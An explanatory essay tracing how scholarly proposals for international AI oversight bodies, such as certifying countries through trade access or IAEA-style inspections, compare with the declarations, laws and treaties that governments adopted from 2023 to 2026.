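# How academic proposals for international AI oversight fared once governments drafted institutions

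## What an international oversight body does, and how a proposal's fate can be traced

International oversight of artificial intelligence means setting rules for AI that apply across borders and checking whether companies or governments follow them. Scholars began designing bodies for this work around 2018 and published many designs in 2023, as chatbots came into wide use. Governments have since passed laws, adopted UN resolutions, opened testing institutes and signed the founding agreement of a new intergovernmental organisation. Parts of these official texts closely resemble the earlier papers. It is harder to tell whether the papers influenced them, and doing so requires some vocabulary, a little history of older agencies and a method for comparing a paper with a law.

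Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can pose risks to public safety. The exact boundary is unsettled. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reports that some authors define the frontier by capability and danger together, some governments define it by the amount of computation behind a model, and some critics dismiss the term as hype. The commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul used only a capability test, whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, but deliberately sets no threshold for size or computation because the boundary moves. That is sensible for research, but a company would find it hard to know in advance whether a rule will cover its next model.

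Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, gives legislators something to count. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step by a computer. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means a speed in operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the amount to a stock and the speed to a flow. Hardware that runs at one petaFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second) for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 86,400 petaFLOP. At that speed per chip, 10,000 chips need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which the United States government chose as a compute threshold in 2023. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. A capability threshold uses a level of measured ability or risk instead.

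### Why national rules looked insufficient

Economists call the harm an activity does to outsiders an externality, and a national regulator has little reason to consider externalities that affect people abroad. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued on this basis that separate national approaches to AI would tend to conflict, harming anyone subject to more than one of them. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) added that developers already build AI through processes that span several countries.

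Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a country may fail to control the risks of AI even on its own territory if it strictly regulates only its own developers. Its residents can still use a model from elsewhere, and a criminal abroad can use that model against them, for instance to write malicious software or devise a dangerous chemical. Most countries regulate AI that is built elsewhere. Developers in the United States made 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and developers in China made 24.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

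Uneven regulation makes matters worse. A firm can relocate to escape strict rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage, and a government without technical staff may pass rules it cannot apply. Ho and colleagues also argued that developers may decline to export to a country whose rules they consider unsuitable, leaving people there without the technology.

Rivalry between states makes an international body seem necessary but also hard to establish. A government that expects large strategic gains from AI may hold back on regulation for fear that others will not follow, and opponents of regulation were already making that argument in 2023. Rivalry also weakens the agreements that governments do reach. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, whose Hiroshima Process keeps developers' risk reports voluntary so that no member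 handicaps its own industry.

None of this proves that every AI rule should be international. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coordination also limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments and can require long negotiations. The three problems also need different remedies. A shared standard that each country enforces for itself would reduce arbitrage somewhat. Rivals who suspect each other of cheating need verification, which means checking that each party keeps an agreement instead of taking its word for it.

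### The functions of such a body, and the agencies that served as models

Ho and colleagues distinguished eight functions, or jobs, that an international AI body might take on. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building expert consensus on benefits and risks, developing frontier AI, and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. For nearly all of these, scholars could point to an organisation that already did something similar in another field.

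The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. These checks, called safeguards, consist of declarations, accounting and inspections. The IAEA has been the favourite model for proposed AI oversight bodies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found the IAEA prominent among the models for new institutions.

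Two other models are UN agencies that deal with transport. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), through which 193 countries cooperate on air travel by its own count, sets standards and audits how well states oversee aviation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which has 176 member states, does comparable work on the safety of shipping and pollution from ships. Its founding convention dates from 1948, but it first met in January 1959, according to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A new AI agency might face a similar delay.

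The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and assesses whether countries meet them. It has only 40 member countries, according to the Bank of Mongolia's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, but FATF says over 200 jurisdictions have committed to its recommendations.

The remaining two make no rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brings scientists together to assess published research for governments. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member states pay jointly for research equipment that few of them could afford alone.

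### What governments sign

An oversight body's functions have only as much force as the document that assigns them. Governments use several kinds of document, and newspapers tend to call them all "agreements".

| Form | Whom it binds | Staff and budget | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | Nobody in law; it is a political promise | None of its own | Governments stop mentioning it |
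| UN General Assembly resolution | The UN's own organs; for states it is mostly a recommendation | Can create a panel or office, which then needs funding | A later resolution |
| Treaty | States that ratify it or otherwise consent to it | Only if its articles create a body | Withdrawal, under the treaty's own terms |
| Statute (an act of a legislature) | People and companies in that jurisdiction | Can create an agency; the legislature votes the money | Repeal by the legislature |
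| Executive order (United States) | Federal agencies; companies only through powers that existing law gives the president | Can direct agencies to open an office with money they already have | One signature by a later president |
| Agency charter | The agency itself, which receives its tasks from it | Usually provides for both | Depends on whether a treaty, a statute or a minister's decision stands behind it |

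The executive order is the easiest of these instruments to undo. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term.

One document can also belong to two rows. The IAEA's founding text, called the "Statute", is both a treaty and an agency charter. The first members had to sign it and then deposit a ratification. Article III lists the agency's functions, Article VII provides for a staff under a Director General, and a General Conference of all members approves the budget. Most AI documents so far contain much less.

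Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored the institutional machinery of fifteen AI instruments and institutions from 0 to 5. Each earned one point for having a published charter, a permanent staff, its own money, a voting procedure, and a clearly defined membership. The European Union's AI Act got 5, the Council of Europe's AI convention 4, and the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue jointly got 3. The summits at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024) got 2 each. A proposal can obtain this machinery without legal force, or the reverse. For example, the AI Principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, bind nobody but still got 4, probably because the OECD had a secretariat and a budget long before it had principles on AI.

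The lowest score in the set, 1, went to WAICO, a Chinese proposal that in June 2026 had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. These scores go out of date quickly. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founding members include Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Governments can therefore still establish such a body by treaty, although the treaty need not provide for any oversight.

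The table does not cover commitments made by companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of large technology firms signed an accord on frontier AI that provides for internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) described it as voluntary, with room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits may well take place, but a company that skips one breaks a promise and no law, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

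### Tracing a proposal function by function

It rarely helps to ask whether governments "adopted" a proposal, because they almost never take or refuse one whole. The better procedure is to split the proposal into its functions and look, for each one, for the official provision that gives somebody that job. Five labels cover what can happen:

- **Kept**: governments adopted the function as proposed.
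- **Narrowed**: they adopted it with less scope or force.
- **Repurposed**: they adopted the mechanism for another end.
- **Dropped**: they left it out.
- **Revived**: they left it out or abandoned it, and took it up again later.

The label describes only the outcome. Evidence about its cause falls into three grades. Influence is *documented* if the official text cites the proposal or if its authors advised the drafters. It is *plausible* if the timing and wording match but no such link is on record. Every other case is *resemblance only*, meaning the official text has not been shown to derive from the proposal.

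In an invented example, two professors propose a World Model Registry with five functions in 2023. In 2025, twelve governments sign a treaty that creates a Compute Office.

| Function in the paper | What the governments wrote | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report every training run above a compute threshold | Article 4 requires the same reports at the same threshold | Kept | Documented: the official commentary cites the paper |
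| Inspectors may enter any large data centre | Article 7 admits them only with the host country's consent | Narrowed | Plausible: the wording matches, and drafting began five months after publication |
| A register of AI chips helps to detect secret training runs | Article 9 creates the register so that members can plan their electricity supply | Repurposed | Resemblance only: energy ministries had wanted one since 2021 |
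| Members stop selling chips to outsiders | No article | Dropped | Nothing to grade |
| Scientists publish a yearly risk assessment | Absent in 2025; members add it by protocol in 2026 | Revived | Documented: one of the professors advised the drafters |

The professors could truthfully say that governments had built their registry, though a critic could truthfully reply that governments kept the duty to report but not the means of catching someone who doesn't. Each function needs its own grade, since drafters may copy one article from a paper and take the next from somewhere else. Drafts can help show why a function is missing from the final treaty. If an early draft contains the ban on chip sales and the final treaty does not, negotiators considered the ban and rejected it. If no draft ever contained it, they may never have heard of it.

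The method's most obvious weakness is the small number of cases. Only a few proposals reached a few governments, once each. Hatz reports that scholars of nuclear history face the same difficulty, because they cannot rerun the 1940s to see whether another plan would have succeeded. Counting the functions that were kept and dropped can suggest which kinds survive drafting, but it cannot support statistical conclusions.

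Influence is also harder to grade when a proposal's authors work for AI companies or advise governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* had eleven authors, including three who worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI, and one who was a contractor to OpenAI. Another, Yoshua Bengio, later chaired the international AI safety reports that governments commissioned. Authors like these may influence a law through a private briefing that leaves no citation, in which case the grade is too low. They may also write down an idea that officials or company lobbyists were already discussing, in which case even a cited paper may get too much credit. A grade of "documented" therefore shows only that a link exists, not how strong it is.

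Several groups also had the same ideas at around the same time. Hatz names ten works between 2019 and 2024 that discuss the IAEA as a model for AI, and three leaders of OpenAI proposed a similar body in a 2023 blog post. A minister who calls for "an IAEA for AI" could have got the phrase from any of them, or from general knowledge. Sometimes the original source is outside AI scholarship. Hatz points out, for example, that the EU's AI Act draws on product safety law. It is therefore worth checking whether a paper and a law both drew on the same older source before crediting the paper.

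Finally, agencies can take on functions that their founding texts don't mention. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American think tank, notes that the IAEA's Statute gives it no mandate for nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material and sites against theft and sabotage. The agency took up this work after recognising in the 1970s that nuclear material needed physical protection, and it now supplies standards, training and review missions. Anyone who read only the Statute would conclude that this function had been dropped. Tracing a proposal for an AI body therefore also requires checking the body's later budgets and work programmes.

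## The institutions scholars proposed, 2018 to 2023

In 2018 Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, made an early case for an international AI agency in the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed a new intergovernmental organisation, to be called the International Artificial Intelligence Organization, that would host policy debates and write standards with experts from government, industry and universities. In August 2023 Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed a different body with the same initials, IAIO, to certify countries' oversight of AI.

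Much of the 2018 paper concerns how much legal force such an organisation should have. Erdélyi and Goldsmith borrowed a test from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Under this test, law is hard if its rules are precise and binding and a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply them, and soft if it falls short on any of these. Erdélyi and Goldsmith saw reasons for both kinds in AI. States could gain a lot by cheating and others would struggle to notice, which favours binding rules and central enforcement. But AI also touches national security, powerful states disagreed about it, and nobody could yet list the problems that needed rules. They therefore proposed starting with an informal body that issues recommendations and voluntary standards, and adding harder powers once states agreed on them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which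 grew into the World Trade Organization (WTO), had followed that path.

They also wanted to start quickly, before governments adopted conflicting policies that would be embarrassing to reverse. But the plan includes no trigger for the move to stronger powers, and they acknowledged that some informal bodies work well because they stay informal.

Others doubted that the world needed such rules. The Center for Data Innovation's *Calls for Global Governance of AI Miss the Mark* (2018) argued that countries with strong research and AI-friendly policies would shape the technology more than countries that hurried to regulate it. That may be right about influence, but it doesn't address harm that crosses borders.

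The proposal reached policy advisers within about a year. A 2019 input paper for the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) repeated the call for a new organisation. When Erdélyi and Goldsmith revised *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* in May 2020, they no longer insisted on one. By then, the OECD had opened an AI policy observatory, UNESCO was drafting ethical standards, and several governments were preparing a Global Partnership on AI. If one of these could do the job, they wrote, adding another institution would be counterproductive. The OECD would first have to find a way to represent non-member countries.

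### One central body or many

The Global Partnership was what remained of a more ambitious plan by Canada and France, which in 2018 proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the climate panel. The United States vetoed the panel at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD. During those talks, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* whether a single global institution was desirable at all. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree: the WTO covers most of world trade policy, while hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment.

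They argue that a central body would have more power and cost less to take part in. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, for years encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, although these are potent greenhouse gases. No environmental body had authority over the separate treaties to resolve the contradiction. The WTO, by contrast, became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. If there were several AI organisations, small states and civil society groups couldn't send people to every meeting, and the organisations would have to compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

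However, central institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties, though it also had a much wider agenda, so the number of countries explains only some of the delay. Once built, a central body gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails publicly, it can discredit better proposals that come later. It also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew.

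Having many bodies lets governments pick the one that suits them, which political scientists call forum shopping. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from one UN agency to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines got a treaty by leaving a slow forum for a new one.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central body matters more than the choice to have one, and that a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For the time being, they recommended monitoring whether existing bodies contradicted each other, worked together and filled gaps. This was prudent, but they didn't say how much conflict would justify a central body, so the monitoring could go on indefinitely. They also weakened their own best example, the WTO, by suggesting that its strength may have come more from the backing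 of the United States than from its structure.

Four years later the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that the world would end up with many overlapping institutions, which scholars call a regime complex.

### Governments that measure AI themselves

An international body would depend on governments knowing what AI systems can do, and in 2021 few had a regular way to find out. Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments build their own capacity to do so.

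Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor AI systems continuously, expanding on occasional audits such as one carried out in the United States. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that accuracy differed markedly between demographic groups. Under the proposal, officials would also track research papers, scores on standard tests, and the computing power that developers use. Language models become more capable with more computation, so a government that knew where the largest amounts were in use would have early warning of who was about to build a powerful system.

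Universities and private firms could do some of the work, but governments would set the objectives and keep the core data and tools. That way officials would acquire technical skills and the results would be more likely to reach policymakers. Whittlestone and Clark worried that nobody would use a measurement office's findings, so they recommended small pilot projects, each tied to a department with a specific need. Without such a programme, they predicted, governments would be caught by surprise and legislate in a hurry, and companies would fund measurements that served their own interests.

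A footnote limits governments to examining what any customer could buy, without seeking privileged access to a company's intellectual property. Officials would therefore test a dangerous model only after it reached the market. The AI safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards went well beyond the paper's proposal by seeking access to models before release.

### Eight functions and four institutions

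In July 2023, Ho and colleagues sorted their eight functions into four model institutions. They left open whether these should be new organisations or extensions of existing ones.

| Function | Institution that would perform it | International efforts under way in mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Support safety research | AI Safety Project | None; British and American plans were exploratory |
| Build consensus on benefits and risks | Commission on Frontier AI | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, International Telecommunication Union |
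| Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | None |
| Spread access to AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | None |
| Set safety standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | The standards bodies ISO and IEC |
| Help countries apply standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Very little |
| Monitor compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Very little |
| Control inputs such as chips | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |

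The last row is somewhat uncertain because the paper's summary table assigns control of inputs to the Governance Organization, but its detailed description of that body covers only standards, implementation and monitoring.

The **Commission on Frontier AI** would be modelled on the IPCC and similar panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer. Ho and colleagues saw that it might have too little research to assess. A recent IPCC report drew on 14,000 papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse by comparison. The Commission might first have to encourage that research through conferences and published agendas. Ho and colleagues also expected governments to politicise its work. Experts from many countries would give it legitimacy but might find it harder to agree, so a smaller and less formal panel could be more useful.

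The precedents for the **Advanced AI Governance Organization** are ICAO, the FATF and the IAEA. The organisation could make national rules compatible by setting standards and helping states adopt them, but managing rivalry between states would also require monitoring. The mildest form of monitoring is self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement. ICAO and the FATF go further with audits, which in some cases also cover enforcement. IAEA-style inspections of large data centres would be the most intrusive option and the hardest to negotiate. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" notes that standards would lag behind the technology and that states would need a reason to join. It also describes the difficulty of deciding which models to cover, because a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next.

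The **Frontier AI Collaborative** would buy or develop AI for countries that commercial developers serve badly. It resembles Gavi, a partnership that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries, and the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. Ho and colleagues doubted that access alone would help much where schools, infrastructure and local businesses are lacking. They also recognised that a system powerful enough to defend members against dangerous AI could itself do great harm if it spread, so the Collaborative might have to exclude some of the states it was meant to serve.

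The **AI Safety Project** would be modeled on CERN and ITER, the international nuclear fusion experiment. Leading researchers would share computers, engineers and access to advanced AI models. The Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build those models, where they may be most useful. Companies might also refuse access, because a visitor could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. The paper offers partial remedies, such as joint appointments for researchers. Some tests need only the interface that customers use, and research on a model's inner workings can often use older models.

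The paper recommended none of the four institutions without reservations, but it came closest with the Commission, whose objective it called worthwhile in most circumstances. It marked monitoring and control of inputs "maybe" as ways of making AI development safe, and "yes" only for managing rivalry between states. A government that later adopted standards without inspections was therefore not necessarily rejecting the paper's advice. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, Ho (2023) added that AI would be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology, so the precedents were only a starting point.

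### Seven models among 49 proposals

In September 2023, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* and found seven institutional models. Maas had also co-written the 2020 paper on centralisation.

| Model | A common precedent | An example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
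| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD | Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organisation |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | The inspection authority that OpenAI's leaders proposed |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board |
| International joint research | CERN | AI Safety Project |
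| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi | Frontier AI Collaborative |

None of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues describe is designed for emergency response. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed one that is, the Geotechnology Stability Board, which would coordinate national regulators to keep rapid changes in AI from destabilising relations between states. Few scholars had worked on emergency response institutions, whereas proposals for enforcement were especially common.

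The review also collected objections. The governance researcher Huw Roberts, for example, pointed out that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, and AI had no such history. The Institute for Law & AI found fewer sustained criticisms of joint research or emergency response, possibly only because fewer people had examined them.

The number 49 reflects what scholars were interested in and is little guide to what governments wanted. Maas and Villalobos looked mainly for proposals to create new institutions. They left out plans that relied on national laws with effects abroad, or on existing treaties and agencies, and warned that states increasingly preferred those routes. They also wrote of the literature that "most of the time proposals are vague".

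### Authors from AI companies

University scholars wrote the papers of 2018 and 2020. Company staff took part from 2021, beginning with Clark of Anthropic. Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees later co-wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper co-written by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The circle of contributors was small. Those two papers share five authors, and Snidal, whose work on hard and soft law Erdélyi and Goldsmith had used, co-wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI*.

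Whittlestone and Clark could reach officials more easily than most academics can. They thanked Ghazi Ahamat, who had written for a British government advisory body on data ethics, for comments on their drafts. They also thanked Matt Clifford, whom the British prime minister later chose to help prepare the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. These contacts make influence plausible, but they don't show that any official used the paper.

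Company authors also had interests in the outcome. The Collaborative might pay frontier developers for access to their models, making Google DeepMind and OpenAI possible suppliers to an institution their own staff helped design. Whittlestone and Clark's footnote ruling out privileged access to intellectual property suited Anthropic, although it may have been included only to make the plan easier to accept. Still, neither paper reads like an industry brief. Ho and colleagues discussed inspections of data centres, and Whittlestone and Clark warned that companies would "mark their own work" if governments took no part in setting standards. The proposals warrant the most caution where company and public interests diverge, above all on access to models and on who pays.

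### What the proposals left open

Ho and colleagues compared two kinds of membership without choosing between them. A club of like-minded countries can decide quickly but may find it harder to bring in others later, while a body open to everyone is slower. They considered it important to cover the countries where frontier developers are based, above all the United States and China.

Maas and Villalobos listed the choice between consensus and simple majority voting among the open questions. That choice determines whether one government can block a safety standard. A few proposals in their review were more specific, and one had member states decide by supermajority.

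The Safety Project and the Collaborative would both need large amounts of computing power. Ho and colleagues noted that staying at the cutting edge is expensive, citing a news report on a $5 billion plan by Anthropic, but gave no budget or formula for dividing the cost. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, had suggested elsewhere that AI companies should fund a global body through unconditional payments.

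Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) left the details to future research, and neither they nor Ho and colleagues drafted treaty articles. An official who wanted to adopt one of these proposals would still have had to define an advanced AI system, specify who could inspect it, and decide what would happen if a member refused.

Ho and colleagues suggested several ways to persuade countries to join: technical help, access to AI or computing power for members, and restrictions on importing AI from countries that the organisation has not certified. These could work on a country that buys its AI and chips abroad, but they would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies sell both. A ban on American AI would also deprive members of many of the best models. Only the few countries in the chip supply chain can offer access to computing power, so if one of the most important of them refused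 to join, the organisation would lose much of its ability to persuade the rest.

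## Certifying countries instead of companies, 2023 to 2025

Ho and colleagues had listed trade restrictions among several ways to persuade countries to join an AI organisation. A month later, in August 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme based on them. Its International AI Organization (IAIO) would examine countries and leave companies to national regulators. It would certify countries whose own oversight met a minimum standard. Uncertified countries would lose access to the markets of certified countries, and possibly to their chips. The paper's twelve authors included Ho, two Microsoft employees, and José Jaime Villalobos, whose review of 49 proposals came out the following month.

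They limited the scheme to civilian AI, meaning everything except systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They expected serious risks to appear first in civilian AI because private firms did most of the frontier work. An agreement on military AI would take longer, and they did not want civilian oversight to wait for it.

### How the scheme would work

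The first step is to agree on minimum standards. Countries that disagree about privacy may still agree about threats to public safety, so the standards would cover only risks on which there is enough consensus. As one possibility, Trager and colleagues sketched a standard under which each country issues three kinds of licence:

- **Models.** A developer needs a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, and describes the data, hardware and training procedure in advance.
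- **Firms.** A company that trains such models needs a licence of its own, which depends on its security and its past compliance.
- **Data centres.** An operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips accounts for every chip it buys and refuses service to unlicensed developers.

National regulators would issue the licences and deal with the firms. The International AI Organization (IAIO) would audit each country to check that it had written the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. A small or poor country that couldn't afford a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms directly, but the country would still have to impose penalties itself.

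The IAIO could not punish anyone, so enforcement would come from conditional market access, under which only certified countries could trade freely in AI products and the inputs needed to make them. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. For example, if a carmaker in a certified country used driving software trained in an uncertified one, other participating states would refuse the car. Participating states could also stop selling AI chips and models to uncertified countries.

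Trade sanctions usually run into a collective-action problem. If a country lets its developers ignore the standards, all the others would benefit from somebody punishing it, but a state that bans its products loses trade, so each prefers to leave the punishment to others. Trager and colleagues suggested making the bans themselves a condition of certification. A member that kept importing from an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. Enforcement would become the default, and members who wanted leniency would have to act together to change the international rules.

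The full proposal treats this duty as an option, to take effect after some lead time. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, goes further by including the import ban in the standards, with the export ban as a possible addition.

The reversal is incomplete, because the IAIO's board still has to withdraw the certificate of a member that doesn't enforce the standards, and it might hesitate to do so if that member has a very large market.

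### When certification pays

An invented example shows how much depends on the number of countries already certified. A country sells $10 billion of AI-related goods and services abroad each year and buys $4 billion. Each dollar of lost trade costs it 30 cents of national income, because some of the workers and capital can be used elsewhere. Meeting the standards would cost $1.2 billion a year, mostly through slower product launches. Certified countries account for the same share of its imports as of its exports, and they all enforce the ban.

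Suppose a country has $10 billion in exports and loses 30% of the value of any sales blocked because it is not certified. If certified countries take 20% of its exports, staying out blocks $2 billion of sales and costs the country $0.6 billion. That is less than the cost of meeting the standards, so it stays out. If they take 70%, staying out costs $2.1 billion, and certification is cheaper.

The duty to enforce makes joining more expensive, because the country must also stop buying from uncertified suppliers. If certified countries account for only 20% of its trade, it would have to give up 80% of its imports, worth $3.2 billion, at a cost of $0.96 billion.

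| Share of trade with certified countries | Yearly cost of staying out | Yearly cost of joining without the duty to enforce | Yearly cost of joining with the duty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.16 billion | Stay out |
| 50% | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion | Join only without the duty |
| 70% | $2.1 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.56 billion | Join |

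A country gains from joining once certified countries buy more than 40% of its exports, or about 57% if the duty applies. The duty is meant to hold a large group together, but the higher threshold makes a small group harder to start. Trager and colleagues say that launching the stricter version would take more political will.

They also warn that a key market's departure could set off a cascade. In the example, if a big member left and the certified share fell from 70% to 50%, this country would save money by leaving too, unless the remaining members dropped the duty. Dropping it is also risky, because the $1.5 billion cost of staying out assumes that other members ban the country's products. If each member leaves the ban to the others, that cost falls to zero.

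The calculation leaves out retaliation, the benefits of safer AI, and access to advanced chips. If the members controlled the supply of those chips, joining could be worthwhile even for a country that sold almost nothing to the other members.

### What audits of countries have achieved

The three models for the IAIO all examine governments and rely on other governments to react. ICAO audits how countries oversee airlines, airports and air navigation, and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses whether countries meet ICAO standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. Failing states also get help. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

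The IMO audits how states apply its shipping standards. Other countries' ports can detain or turn away the ships of a country that falls short. FATF checks a country's laws and, separately, uses eleven defined outcomes to assess whether they work. It puts countries with weak measures on a "grey" or "black" list.

Trager and colleagues cite encouraging figures. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments agreed to found ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

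Neither figure isolates the effect of audits. ICAO began its universal audit programme only in 1999, and by then aircraft, navigation and national regulators had all improved greatly. The FATF figure measures compliance with recommendations, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess. The paper also cites stronger evidence, a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. It found that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects, which supports the market-access part of the scheme more than the auditing.

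### Why not an agency like the IAEA

Trager and colleagues preferred this design to international inspections mainly because it protects secrets. An inspector who checks a frontier model may have to learn how its developer built it, and rival governments would suspect each other of using inspectors to get that information. Under the IAIO, only the developer's own government would see the details.

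The proposal also called for faster enforcement than the IAEA's. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the process is slow and political. The Council's permanent members at least share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests diverge on AI regulation. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons. An AI body that exempted the leading states in the same way would miss most frontier developers.

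Auditors who cannot look inside the leading laboratories must rely on what the national regulator tells them, and a government that wants its companies to win has a reason to report on them favorably. The paper offers partial remedies. The IAIO could keep a register of AI chips to help it judge whether a country's account was complete, and it could copy the IAEA's rules for handling national intelligence, such as confidential briefings for a few trusted staff. The paper predicts that leading states would still withhold some information that would have served the public.

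"International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach" called for a global summit to start the process, with governments agreeing on the structure of the International AI Organization (IAIO) within six months. They would decide which risks it covered, how it would write standards and how it would work with national regulators. The standards could follow later. The paper cited the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a precedent, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in 1944, but noted that talks take much longer when countries' interests diverge. Britain had already announced an AI summit for late 2023. If that summit had started the process, the structure would have been due by about May 2024.

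### What governments wrote instead

No government took up the whole scheme, but several official texts from 2023 to 2025 contain something close to one of its parts.

| Part of the proposal | Nearest official provision | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards for frontier AI | The G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers | Narrowed | Resemblance only |
| National regulators deal with firms | Authorities under the EU's AI Act | Kept, within the EU | Resemblance only: the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 |
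| An international body audits countries | States report to a conference under the Council of Europe's AI convention | Narrowed | Resemblance only |
| Import bans on AI from uncertified countries | None; the EU sets conditions for products and companies | Dropped | Nothing to grade |
| Export controls on chips | The US AI Diffusion Rule | Repurposed, then withdrawn | Resemblance only |
| Certified states must enforce the regime | Deals under the AI Diffusion Rule to align partners' export controls | Repurposed, then withdrawn | Resemblance only |

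At the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that many risks from AI are inherently international, and undertook to identify shared risks and build domestic policies. They expressly accepted that those policies might differ with national circumstances and legal systems. The Declaration provides for no certifying body or trade measures. Governments had still not agreed on a structure for an IAIO when they met again in Seoul in May 2024.

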